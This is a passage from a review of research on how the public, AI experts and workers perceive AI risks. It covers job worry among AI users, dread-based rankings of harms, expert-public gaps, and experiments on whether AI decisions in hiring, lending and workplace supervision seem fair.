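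All three effects had disappeared when Noy and Zhang surveyed the participants again two weeks and two months later. By the second follow-up, 42% of the people who had been given ChatGPT were using it in their jobs, against 27% of the control group. The follow-up could hardly have detected whether this extra use made people more worried. Even if using ChatGPT at work raised a person's concern by half a standard deviation, a 15-point difference in use would raise the group average by only 0.075 standard deviations, which is less than the standard error of roughly 0.10 with about 376 people still answering.

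Neither experiment followed people through sustained use of a tool at work. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Ardecani and Hezaveh, 2026) compares the answers of 124 employees of North Carolina's Department of Transportation before and after they tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, for eight weeks in 2025.

The study reports separately on people whose acceptance of Copilot fell and on everyone else. With the two groups combined, the share concerned about accuracy fell from about 75% to 44%, and the share concerned about privacy and data fell from 56% to 22%. The share concerned about jobs and skills rose from about 17% to 44%. Among the 21 people whose acceptance fell, the number with that concern rose from one to ten. The share with no concerns roughly doubled, to 39%.

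The pilot had no comparison group, so news about AI during those eight weeks could have caused some of the change. The training covered privacy and the need to check everything Copilot produced, which may have calmed staff more than the tool did. The "job/skills" category includes over-reliance and weaker critical thinking, so not all of the increase is fear of unemployment.

Shoghli and colleagues also sorted staff by how useful, easy to use and trustworthy they expected Copilot to be. Of the 35 most sceptical, 14 became more positive, and of the 19 most enthusiastic, 13 became less so. Experience may have corrected both extremes, but the same pattern could arise because people who give extreme answers in one survey tend to give less extreme ones in the next, whatever happens in between.

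### Whether calm people choose AI

Earlier research had mostly linked familiarity with approval. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, cite German studies in which people who knew more about AI saw lower risks, and another study in which people with experience of AI were more likely to support its use in cars and surgery, but not in weapons. They expected to find the same pattern among ChatGPT users. Such correlations would also appear if people who were already optimistic about AI were more likely to use it.

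In Anthropic's survey, daily users of AI were less worried than non-users by 16 points about both job loss and cognitive dependency. If using AI at work reassured people about work in particular, the gap should be larger for job loss, though this is only a rough check. People who used AI every day both at work and at home, about 6% of Americans, were less worried than the public about every harm on the list. This pattern seems to reflect temperament more than experience at work. Nearly two-thirds of these heavy users described themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public, and Anthropic thinks their outlook probably explains their lower worry.

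Education does not seem to explain how worried the heaviest users are about job loss. Postgraduates were nearly ten points more worried than people with a high school education or less, and the heaviest users are more likely than others to be graduates, so education alone would predict that they worry more than average.

The British experiment suggests how much of the gap between users and non-users comes from use rather than selection. Half an hour of ChatGPT made people 7 to 10 points less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity or to want limits on it, while EIG found a 31-point gap between users and non-users on jobs in general. The comparison is loose because the questions differ and months of use might have a larger effect than half an hour. But it is consistent with use calming people somewhat and selection explaining more of the gap. On risk to one's own job, the experiment found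 no calming effect on average, so selection may explain nearly all of EIG's 18-point gap.

Anthropic (2026) tried to account for selection in a separate survey of its own customers. It linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to records of their sessions and measured how often each person handed Claude a whole task with little further input. Those who did this more often thought AI could do more of their work, yet they were more optimistic about its effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. The results barely changed when Anthropic controlled for how long each person had used Claude, as a proxy for enthusiasm.

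That is a weak stand-in, because some people sign up early out of curiosity and others join late and become devoted users. Anthropic also excluded anyone with fewer than five recent sessions, so the sample mostly missed people who had tried Claude and given up on it, perhaps because they disliked what it meant for their work. The company acknowledges that selection could still explain the result.

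Selection may also make heavy users look more worried in Hartley's data. People's jobs partly determine how many hours they spend with AI, and the jobs that demand many hours may be the ones AI threatens most. Hartley and colleagues compared people within broad occupational groups, but a group such as computing includes both junior web developers and research directors. Comparing users with non-users may therefore mostly reflect users' existing optimism, while comparing hours among people who use AI at work may mostly reflect how much AI threatens their jobs. That would produce both findings without AI use changing anybody's mind, though nobody has tested this directly.

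### Any use and intense use

Worry may fall with the first few uses of AI and rise again with heavy use, in which case both EIG and Hartley could be right. EIG compared non-users with everyone else, while Hartley's clearest result concerns extra hours of use among people who already used AI at work.

However, Hartley and colleagues also compared users with non-users, and found that users were more afraid there too. The studies' different definitions of a user could still explain the conflicting results. People who used AI only privately, 28% of EIG's sample, count as users in EIG's comparison but as non-users in Hartley's, which concerned AI at work. If these people were very calm, they would lower the average worry of both EIG's users and Hartley's non-users.

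On the estimates above, regrouping EIG's workers by whether they used AI at work would make work users more worried about their careers than other workers only if fewer than one in ten private users saw a threat to theirs. That would be a remarkably low rate, since about 36% of people who used no AI saw such a threat. The difference in definitions probably explains some of the disagreement, but not all of it.

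Anthropic's survey is harder to reconcile with the idea that intensity of use matters, because people who used AI daily for work are fairly intense users, and they worried less than non-users. The Claude users who delegated most were also the most hopeful. But daily use is a cruder measure than hours, since it includes somebody who asks one quick question every morning. Ford's evidence on heavy users helps little here because it dates from before most people had used a chatbot.

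### Worry for oneself and worry for others

The studies conflict much less than they appear to about jobs in general. AI users in EIG's study were much less likely to see a threat to jobs, and daily users in Anthropic's worried less about job loss, though the question did not specify whose job. Hartley and colleagues asked only about the respondent's own job, so their finding does not contradict either result.

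EIG also asked respondents about their own careers, and users were again calmer than non-users. The distinction between self and society can't explain this. If using AI made people fear for themselves while reassuring them about everyone else, EIG's users should have been at least as worried as non-users about their own careers.

Users still worry more about other people's jobs than their own. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, 10% thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job within a year for any reason. Of those, 38% attributed the expected loss to AI, and they made up about 4% of the whole sample. More than a third of respondents gave a junior colleague a greater than 60% chance of losing their job. These respondents know AI well, and many see it as a danger to somebody's job, which is close to the attitude Haslberger and colleagues inferred from support for training.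 Non-users could hold the same view, however, and EIG found the same gap between self and others across its whole sample.

The remaining disagreement may come from the wording of the questions. The same may be true of the University of Exeter's eight-country survey, which also found users calmer. EIG asked respondents whether they saw AI as a threat to their career, an opportunity, or neither on balance, so hopes could cancel out fears. That could not happen with Hartley's question, which asked about the chance of losing a job.

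Using AI may raise excitement and worry at once, as Noy and Zhang found in the hours after people first tried ChatGPT. In the North Carolina pilot, the number of people with no concerns rose, but so did the number worried about jobs and skills. A copywriter who now finishes a day's work by lunchtime could therefore tell EIG that AI is an opportunity and still put her chance of losing her job at 25%.

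## Rating studies of dread and the ranking of harms

A person's occupation and AI use help predict how much they worry about AI, especially about losing their own job. These factors explain less well why that person worries more about some harms than others. Psychologists who study risk look for qualities, such as dread, that make one hazard seem worse than another. The evidence suggests that these qualities are better than occupation at predicting how people rank AI harms, although the main AI studies measure dread only indirectly.

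### How the psychometric method works

Slovic set out the method in a 1987 article, *Perception of Risk*. Researchers ask respondents to rate hazards, such as nuclear power, pesticides and motorcycles, on many qualities. These include whether people can control the hazard, whether it could kill many people at once, whether those at risk chose to be exposed, and how new it is. The researchers then average the ratings to give each hazard one score per quality.

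Many of these scores rise and fall together. Hazards that people call uncontrollable, for example, they also tend to call catastrophic and involuntary. Factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many correlated measures with a few underlying ones, reduces most of the qualities to two factors, dread and unfamiliarity. The average rating of hazard h on quality q is then approximately

x(h, q) = a(q) × D(h) + b(q) × U(h) + error,

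where D is the hazard's dread score, U is its unfamiliarity score, and a and b measure how closely the quality follows each factor. Suppose that a is 0.9 and b is 0.1 for "uncontrollable", and the reverse for "new". A hazard that is two standard deviations above average on dread and one above on unfamiliarity should score 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 on "uncontrollable" and 1.1 on "new".

Slovic found that dread mattered more to laypeople's judgments of risk than unfamiliarity did. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier they thought it and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. This finding doesn't settle whether regulators should give dread any weight. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association*, describe AI as a typical new hazard that seems hard to control, so the method predicts that people will find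 it risky.

Averaging the answers removes the differences between respondents. The averages can therefore explain why people rate nuclear power as riskier than motorcycles, but not why one person rates both as riskier than another does. Occupation varies between respondents, so it could explain some of the variation among them even if dread explained nearly all the variation among hazards.

Rafe and colleagues grouped 5,255 US adults by the pattern of their answers to nine Pew questions about AI. The largest group, labeled "concerned pragmatists", made up 43% of the sample, and another 29% were in a group labeled "extreme alarm". Groups that were more concerned about AI also thought that driving hazards in their own community were more serious. Part of a person's worry about AI may therefore come from a general tendency to see danger, which has little to do with their job or any special quality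 of AI.

### How Germans rated 71 statements about AI

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler version of the method, with ratings of risk and benefit in place of Slovic's longer list of qualities. The researchers wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "creates many jobs" and "determines warfare". Each of 1,100 German adults rated a random 15 of them, so each statement received about 230 sets of ratings. Respondents judged how likely each development was, how risky for them personally, how harmful for society, how useful, and whether it would be positive or negative if it happened. The researchers converted the answers to scales from −100 to +100 and called the positive-or-negative rating "value".

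The average statement scored 13 for likelihood, 35 for risk, −5 for benefit and −20 for value. Respondents gave the highest risk scores to criminals misusing AI (68), AI supervising people's private lives (67), AI determining warfare (66), AI administering justice (65) and AI making political decisions (63). "Destroys many jobs" ranked 18th of the 71 statements for risk, at 49, and "destroys humanity" ranked 28th, at 42.

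The statements at the top mostly describe AI that watches, judges, governs or attacks people who have little say in it. This fits the idea of dread, but it is an inference, because Brauner and colleagues did not ask how controllable or catastrophic each development seemed. The answers to their governance question also fit. When asked to pick one priority, 45% of respondents chose human control and supervision of AI, 13% chose transparency, and 5% chose diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.

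Brauner and colleagues then used regression to estimate how the average risk and benefit scores of a statement predicted its value. With scores written as fractions of 100, the result was

value = 0.014 − 0.504 × risk + 0.710 × benefit.

The statement "Destroys many jobs" had a risk score of 0.487 and a benefit score of −0.136. The equation predicts a value of 0.014 − 0.245 − 0.097 = −0.33, close to the actual value of −0.34. Across the 71 statements, risk and benefit explained about 96% of the variation in value.

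That figure is less impressive than it looks, because someone who dislikes the idea of AI judges will probably rate them as risky, useless and bad. Averaging across 230 people also removes most of the individual disagreement. When Brauner and colleagues instead predicted each person's average risk rating, age and gender explained 4% of the variation, and adding readiness for technology and for AI raised this to 6%. They did not report results by occupation.

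Respondents barely distinguished the risk to themselves from the harm to society when they rated the same statement. The two ratings correlated at 0.93, so the researchers dropped the rating of harm to society. Respondents did distinguish the two across different statements. They thought it likely that AI would destroy many jobs (46) but unlikely that it would threaten their own professional future (−18), and they gave that threat a risk score of only 15. American workers in the Boston Fed's survey showed a similar gap between their own jobs and other people's. Retirees, who made up 23% of the German sample, explain some of the German gap.

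Ratings of likelihood were almost uncorrelated with ratings of value (0.05) and only weakly correlated with ratings of risk (0.15). Respondents thought it unlikely that AI would administer justice (−29), yet they rated this the fourth riskiest statement on the list. They seem to have rated how bad a development would be without weighting it by its probability. A regulator who reads the risk scores as expected harm will therefore overrate some harms that respondents consider improbable.

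### Fear of AI in other people's jobs

Dread depends on the hazard, but it may also depend on whose job AI would do. In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Respondents first rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly someone in each occupation should have each of eight traits, including warmth, fairness, sincerity and intelligence. They then watched a one-minute video about AI and rated how strongly AI could have the same traits at its full potential. Finally, they rated how afraid they were of AI in each occupation.

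For each occupation, Dong and colleagues counted the traits on which a respondent thought AI could at least match the level the job requires. If the respondent thinks a judge needs a fairness of 95 and a warmth of 40, and that AI could reach 80 on fairness and 45 on warmth, then warmth counts and fairness does not. The count runs from 0 to 8, and they predicted that fear would fall as the count rose.

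The prediction was correct, but the effect on individuals was tiny. Each additional trait that a person thought AI could match was associated with about one point less fear, so someone who thought AI could match all eight would be only about eight points less afraid than someone who thought it could match none. The number of matching traits explained 0.4% of the variation in fear.

The result looked much stronger when Dong and colleagues averaged the answers for each occupation in each country, which left 120 averages. The count then explained 40% of the variation, but 15% once they accounted for people everywhere fearing AI more in some occupations than in others. The relationship did not run in the expected direction in China, Japan or Turkey, which were also the least fearful countries. The researchers had preregistered the prediction for individuals, committing to it before they collected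 data, but the country-level analysis was exploratory.

The study also does not establish that the mismatch causes the fear. Someone who dislikes the idea of an AI judge may rate AI as unfair for that reason, and Dong and colleagues did not control for anxiety about job loss.

Their respondents were mostly rating occupations that other people hold. Presumably few were judges, and the researchers did not separately analyse those who were doctors or journalists. The questions mainly measure how people feel about AI treating, judging or managing them, so respondents were answering as potential patients or defendants. Their fears also did not follow how exposed each occupation is to AI. Writers rank among the most exposed workers, yet AI journalists were the least or second-least feared in 17 of the 20 countries. AI judges were the most or second-most feared in all 20, and were feared more than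 the mismatch of traits predicted. A judge can imprison someone who never chose to appear in court, which is close to Slovic's idea of dread.

### Present harms and catastrophe

Human extinction does not come first in the ranking of AI harms, as it should if dread alone decided the order. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

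Participants worried more about present harms, including biased decisions and job losses, than about a future catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe increased their fear of it but did not reduce their worry about present harms. This is good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from discrimination or fraud, at least in the short term. Participants saw only one set of headlines, so the results don't show what years of such coverage would do. The finding also may not apply to legislatures, which have far less time to divide among several problems than survey respondents do.

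In the German ratings, the risk scores for "destroys many jobs" and "destroys humanity" were only seven points apart, but the likelihood scores were 66 points apart, at 46 and −20. People may worry more about present harms such as job losses chiefly because they think those harms are much more likely. If so, a change in the perceived probability of catastrophe could quickly change the public's ranking, even if nobody changed their mind about how bad it would be.

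The extinction scores also show the limits of quick ratings. On a scale where −100 is the worst possible answer, the public rated "destroys humanity" at −43 on average, milder than the −51 it gave to AI supervising private life. Few people can believe that surveillance would be worse than extinction. Some respondents probably avoided the ends of the scale, answered carelessly or did not take the statement seriously.

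### Disagreement about probability and about values

Two groups can rank harms differently because they expect different things to happen or because they judge the same events differently. Better evidence might help settle a disagreement about what will happen, but it will not show how much a lost job matters compared with a cheaper service.

A second paper, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), compared the 1,100 Germans' ratings of the 71 statements with those of 119 academic AI researchers. On average, the researchers thought the developments described were more likely (25 against the public's 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5).

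| Statement | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: researchers | Value: public | Value: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI destroys many jobs | 46 | 57 | −34 | 3 |
| AI creates many jobs | −31 | 16 | −5 | 44 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | 18 | −24 | −46 | −51 |
| AI destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | −43 | −81 |
| AI prefers certain groups of people | 13 | 67 | −33 | −59 |

Each statement received only about 25 ratings from researchers, so a gap of less than roughly 25 points could easily be due to chance. By this standard, the public and the researchers agreed on how likely AI is to destroy many jobs but disagreed on how bad that would be. They agreed on how bad loss of control would be, but the public thought it much more likely. The researchers thought AI favouring certain groups was both more likely and worse than the public did. Brauner and colleagues write that the public is more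 negative than the researchers about AI destroying humanity, but their own figures show the opposite.

The disagreement over jobs is probably not only about values. Unlike the public, the researchers also thought it fairly likely that AI would create many jobs. People who expect new jobs to replace old ones can be less worried about job losses, so the researchers may have had a different forecast in mind when they rated the same words.

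Brauner and colleagues also argue that researchers give less weight to risk than the public does when they judge AI overall. Across people, the effect of perceived risk on value was −0.195 among researchers and −0.361 among the public. Across statements, however, the effects were almost identical, at −0.483 and −0.504. The evidence that the two groups weigh risk differently is therefore mixed, but there is stronger evidence that they estimate risk and benefit differently.

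Age explains part of the gap in perceived risk between the researchers and the public, which is about half a standard deviation based on the reported test statistics. The researchers' median age was 36.5 and the public's was 51. Among the German public, people who were 14.5 years older perceived about 0.2 standard deviations more risk. If age had the same effect on the researchers, it would account for roughly two-fifths of the gap. The researchers were also 78% male, came from several countries and answered in English.

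### What Pew found among AI experts

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* is a larger comparison, covering 5,410 US adults and 1,013 US-based AI experts surveyed between August and October 2024. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Pew did not weight their answers, because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession.

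Experts were about as worried as the public about some AI harms and much less worried about others. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* that 70% of experts and 66% of the public were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. The share for bias was 55% in both groups. Fewer experts than members of the public were this concerned about loss of human connection (37% and 57%), and the gap was wider for job loss (25% and 56%).

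Much of the gap on job loss comes from different forecasts. Pew also asked whether AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, and 64% of the public and 39% of experts thought it would. If only people who expect fewer jobs are highly concerned about job loss, then 88% of the public who expect fewer jobs are highly concerned (56/64), compared with 64% of such experts (25/39). If the experts kept their forecasts but worried at the public's rate, 34% of them would be highly concerned, rather than 25%. If the public kept its forecasts but worried at the experts' rate, 41% would be highly concerned, rather than 56%. On that assumption, forecasts account for 16 to 22 points of the 31-point gap, depending on the order of the calculation, and the rest reflects how much people worry about the job losses they expect.

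Conference speakers are themselves an occupational group, and Pew found that 76% of them expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. They may be calm about jobs because they know more about AI, because they stand to gain from it, or because optimism about it led them into the field. Self-interest may explain why 39% of experts at private companies had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of those at universities. The two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI, so the gap was specific to companies, which employ only the first group. But the gap could also exist because people who distrust companies choose to work at universities.

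The forecasts date from 2024, when AI was much less capable, so the experts may expect more job losses today. The two groups already agreed on regulation, with 56% of experts and about six in ten of the public worrying more that the US government would do too little than too much.

### The gender gap

Women tend to be more wary of AI than men, and the gap is wider among AI experts than among the public. Among the experts in Pew's survey, 36% of women and 63% of men thought AI would be good for the United States over twenty years, compared with 12% of women and 22% of men among the public. Among experts, 24% of women and 11% of men were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 55% and 46% among the public.

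McClain and colleagues found that female and male experts were about equally concerned about job loss, but the women were far more concerned about data misuse, bias and inaccurate information. Women are overrepresented in the occupations where people already use AI most for work tasks, but if personal stakes explained the gender gap in concern, it should be widest on job loss. Among the public, most gender differences on specific harms were minimal, though 63% of women and 52% of men were highly concerned about loss of human connection.

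Female experts may worry more about bias because it is more likely to harm them, which would give them a personal stake apart from their jobs. Of these women, 27% thought the people who design AI take women's views into account well, compared with 50% of male experts. Women in the field may also specialise more often in subjects such as ethics, where they would see more cases of harm. Pew's figures cannot separate these explanations.

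The gap between women and men is not universal. In Brauner's German sample, they did not differ significantly in how risky they thought AI was. Women gave AI a slightly lower value, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for how ready people felt to use technology and AI. Familiarity may therefore explain the small gap in Germany, but it is a poor explanation for the gap among Pew's experts, who all work with AI.

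### How risk specialists rank the same harms

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists in AI risk to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons between survey rounds and may revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk in their area, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

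If governments and companies took no new measures, the panel expected the most severe harm from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The order of these five means little, since their average severity ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. With "pragmatic" measures, the panel still estimated a chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks, one of which was inequality and unemployment.

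| Harm type | US public, highly concerned | US AI experts, highly concerned | German public, risk score | AI researchers, risk score | Delphi panel, chance of catastrophe with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 56% | 25% | 49 | 46 | 11% (with inequality) |
| Discrimination | 55% | 55% | 38 | 62 | 5–10% |
| False information | 66% | 70% | – | – | 5–10% |
| Criminal misuse | – | – | 68 | 78 | 12% (weapons and cyberattacks) |
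| Loss of human control | – | – | 57 | 44 | 9% (misaligned AI) |

The columns use different scales, so only the order within each column is comparable. The public and the specialists both place misuse near the top. They differ more on catastrophic risks from AI itself, which the specialists rank higher, contrary to the usual picture of calm experts and frightened laypeople. The panel put dangerous capabilities at the top of its list, whereas the American and British participants in the Zurich experiments worried more about present harms.

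The answer also depends on which experts researchers ask. Brauner's academics rated the destruction of humanity as very unlikely, while Saeri's panel put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities within five years at 21.5% without new measures. The questions differ, since extinction is far worse than a million deaths. But the panel's members also study AI risk for a living, some had put themselves forward, and each rated only the risks they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more concerned than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than good forecasters do.

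The financial threshold makes it easier for unemployment to count as catastrophic. If 1.7 million workers each lost a year's pay of $60,000, the total loss would exceed $100 billion. Few people would dread that as much as a million deaths, but the scale classes both as catastrophic. The panel could therefore have given unemployment a high figure while expecting job losses to be widespread and costly but not especially terrifying.

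Saeri and colleagues also asked every panellist to name the three risks that concerned them most over the same five years, including risks outside their own field. No more than 27% named any single risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but 20th for severity, so even specialists' concerns differ from their own estimates of harm. Dread may be part of the reason, or the severity scale may leave out things they care about.

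### Whether dread or occupation predicts the ranking

Occupation can change a ranking only if it affects worry about some harms more than others. If accountants rated their worry about every harm ten points higher than roofers did, both groups would put the harms in the same order. The useful evidence is therefore about how the gap between occupational groups varies from harm to harm.

There is little sign of such differences outside job loss. The AI researchers and the German public in Brauner's study differ greatly in work, knowledge and probably income, yet the values they gave to the 71 statements correlated at 0.86. Part of this agreement comes from the wording, since almost anyone will prefer "improves our health" to "divides society". But if occupation strongly affected how people rank AI's harms and benefits, these two groups should have disagreed more.

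The qualities of the hazard explain the ratings better than occupational exposure does, though not always in the way Slovic's theory predicts. Lack of control and lack of choice fit the high risk scores for surveillance, AI judges and AI in war. Catastrophic potential fits less well, because the public ranks extinction below job losses. Perceived probability seems to explain that ranking when researchers ask people how worried they are, and dread matters more when they ask how bad something would be. None of these studies tested the two explanations directly by having workers from more and less exposed occupations rate each harm for control, choice and catastrophe.

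When a regulator compares harms, the rank of job loss depends more than any other harm's on whom the pollsters asked. Of the four harms with published figures in Pew's survey, job loss ranked third and bias last for the public, while bias ranked second and job loss last for AI experts. The experts' forecasts explain at least half of the gap on job loss, and their personal prospects may explain some of the rest.

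## Experiments on whether AI decisions seem fair

Fairness experiments test the effect of personal stakes more directly than rating studies, in which people judge how bad a harm would be in general. In a fairness experiment, people judge one decision, such as a refused loan, and researchers can vary who loses out while keeping everything else the same. So far, these experiments show that losing out makes an AI decision seem less fair to some people but not to others, and that people also object to AI in jobs that few of them hold.

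### Discrimination against oneself and against others

*Questioning Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2024) reports an online experiment with 604 US adults, run in August 2022. Each participant thought of a friend of a different race but the same gender, age, education and economic status. They read nine scenarios in which the two of them used the same automated system and one got a worse result. In one scenario a banking website charged one of them a higher interest rate, and in another an airport kiosk cleared one and sent the other to an immigration officer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to get either the better or the worse result in all nine scenarios.

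The researchers compared 162 people of colour with 442 white participants. The table shows how much each group's average rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed when the system disadvantaged the participant instead of the friend.

| Rating | People of colour | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the outcome | −0.48 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in the system | −0.40 | +0.28 |
| Tendency to question the outcome | +0.47 | −0.68 |
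| Negative emotion | +0.79 | −0.23 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of the outcome in everyday life | +0.11 (not significant) | −0.82 |

People of colour rated the outcome less fair when it went against them, by a little under half a standard deviation. White participants trusted the system more when it disadvantaged them and questioned the result less, so a simple dislike of losing does not explain both groups' responses. Kim and colleagues say that the two groups' fairness ratings also moved in opposite directions, but the white participants' ratings rose by only 0.05 points, which is well within chance.

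The participants probably used what they knew about discrimination to interpret the scenarios, which never said that race caused the difference. A white participant whose Black friend gets the better interest rate may attribute it to something ordinary, such as credit history, and may suspect bias only when the friend gets the worse rate. The last row of the table fits this explanation, since white participants thought the outcome much less likely when they were the ones who lost.

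The fairness question is a weakness because it asked how fair the outcome was "for you", although it was the participant's friend who had lost out. Some participants may have answered that the result was completely fair for them.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that people judge discrimination more harshly when it costs them money, but their results only partly support this. Participants rated higher insurance premiums, lower-paid job recommendations and higher interest rates as the least fair of the nine outcomes. But they rated losing a job to a friend who did equally well in an automated interview among the three fairest, even though few losses cost more. They also thought this outcome was the most likely to happen to them, so perhaps they were used to unexplained rejections.

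An average over the whole sample would have hidden most of this. White participants made up 73% of the sample, so being the target changed the average fairness rating by 0.73 × 0.05 − 0.27 × 0.48, or about −0.09 points. A national average could hide differences between occupations in the same way. If only a few kinds of exposed worker objected strongly to AI decisions, the average would barely change.

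### Algorithms compared with human decision-makers

All of Kim's scenarios involved machines, so they cannot show whether people judge machines more harshly than humans. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues predicted that people would judge machines less harshly. They did so despite considering two reasons to expect harsher judgment. One algorithm can reject thousands of applicants, where a prejudiced recruiter might reject hundreds, and people tend to condemn unusual acts more than common ones.

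Researchers ran eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring. The participants included Americans recruited online, a sample designed to resemble the British population, and employees of Norwegian technology firms. In the first study, 240 Americans read about either a human resources specialist or an algorithm that rated CVs from one to five stars and marked women down. The researchers modelled the case on a recruiting tool that Amazon built and then scrapped.

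In experiments by Bigman and colleagues, people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. The researchers attribute this to participants' belief that an algorithm is less likely than a person to act out of prejudice. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm, rather than their staff, reduced gender inequality.

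The harm to the rejected women was the same in both versions. A regulator who judged the seriousness of discrimination by public anger would therefore underrate cases involving algorithms, even though these may affect more people.

Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) ran a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands for *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*. Participants held public organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. They held an organisation more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself than if it had bought it.

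People may expect more of a government than of a company. Dutch respondents also had a recent scandal to remember, in which a government system for detecting fraud wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating on childcare benefits. The cabinet resigned over it in 2021. Both teams asked about the organisation's responsibility, so the choice of question probably does not explain the whole difference.

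Fairness judgments also depend on what people have in mind when they answer. Florian Stoeckel and his colleagues asked more than 11,000 adults in eight European countries how likely they were to face discrimination from AI and from human recruiters when applying for a public-sector job, and randomly varied which question came first. University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that people asked about AI first were more concerned about human recruiters than people asked about humans first. Those asked about humans first were less concerned about AI.

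Stoeckel attributes this to people comparing human and AI decision-makers, and noticing each one's faults more when the other is an alternative. In the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, he warns that anyone who wants the public to accept AI could dwell on human failings instead of showing that a particular system is fair.

The same result could arise without any comparison, if people just keep their second answer close to their first. For example, people might rate the risk from AI at 50 out of 100 when asked about it first, and the risk from humans at 40 when asked about that first. If everyone's second answer then moved halfway towards their first, both second answers would be 45, which is five points higher for humans and five points lower for AI. This explanation works only if people start out more worried about AI than about human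 recruiters, while Stoeckel's fits best if they start out more worried about humans. Comparing only the first answers would show which they worry about more.

Under either explanation, a regulator who commissioned two polls on AI hiring could get different levels of concern just by changing the order of the questions. The effect appeared even though respondents were estimating a risk to themselves, where one might expect firmer views.

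### AI as a safety supervisor

A worker may also think an AI system unfair because of how it treats people day to day. Nikolova (2026), in *Let Me Check on You*, tested this in October and November 2025 with 2,172 Dutch adults from a nationally representative panel. Participants read about a 40-year-old assembly-line worker and rated the worker's job. They then learned that the factory was introducing a system to spot faulty machines, missing protective equipment and signs of fatigue, and to recommend action such as taking a break. They were randomly assigned to read that trained human supervisors, AI, or both together ran the system, and then rated the job again.

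Respondents thought AI would be about as effective as human supervisors at improving safety. But compared with human supervision, AI supervision lowered their ratings of the worker's job satisfaction by 0.15 standard deviations, how meaningful the work was by 0.11, and its value to society by 0.10. It lowered their ratings of respect for workers' dignity and privacy much more, by 0.39 and 0.44.

Adding a human supervisor to the AI barely changed the scores, although Nikolova had expected it to soften these effects. One possible reason is that the AI would still be monitoring workers. The finding suggests that companies may not make AI monitoring more acceptable by keeping a person involved. However, respondents were judging an imagined factory, and Nikolova did not test what real workers think after a year under such a system.

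Respondents did not think the worker deserved higher pay for working under AI. Economists would expect them to, since employers often have to pay more for unpleasant jobs. Nikolova suggests that people may see wages as a reward for productivity, or may judge what a job is like separately from what it should pay. Researchers who asked only whether the worker's pay was fair would have missed the objection to AI supervision.

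About half of the respondents were working, and Nikolova found no clear difference between their reactions and those of other respondents. If personal stakes mattered, people who could find themselves under such a system might object more than pensioners, and her estimate is too imprecise to rule that out. AI lowered perceived job satisfaction by 0.07 standard deviations more among working people, with a standard error of 0.09, so their true reaction could be nearly three times as strong as that of other respondents, or close to zero.

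Nikolova also checked whether reactions varied with age, sex, education, income or personality. High earners expected the combined system to reduce job satisfaction considerably more than other people did. But this was one of 40 such tests, and two were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce.

### Jobs that people want to keep human

In *Why (Not) Use AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 participants whether developers should build certain AI systems at all. One hundred participants judged systems that would do the work of a lawyer, a primary school teacher, an IT support specialist, a telemarketer and an official who decides who qualifies for government benefits. The other 97 judged five personal health tools, such as one for medical advice.

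Support averaged 84% for the health tools and 59% for the systems that replace workers. These shares are converted from average scores of 0.68 and 0.18, as the researchers scored each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as −1. Support for the five replacement systems ranged from 38% for the AI teacher to 83% for the most popular.

Participants also had to give their reasons, which the researchers classified using a language model. Some reasons weighed benefits against drawbacks, such as the time a system would save. Others appealed to a rule, such as that it would be wrong for a machine to do the job at all. Rule-based reasons were more common among people who rejected a system. Developers can answer complaints about drawbacks with evidence of better performance, but that evidence doesn't address objections based on a rule.

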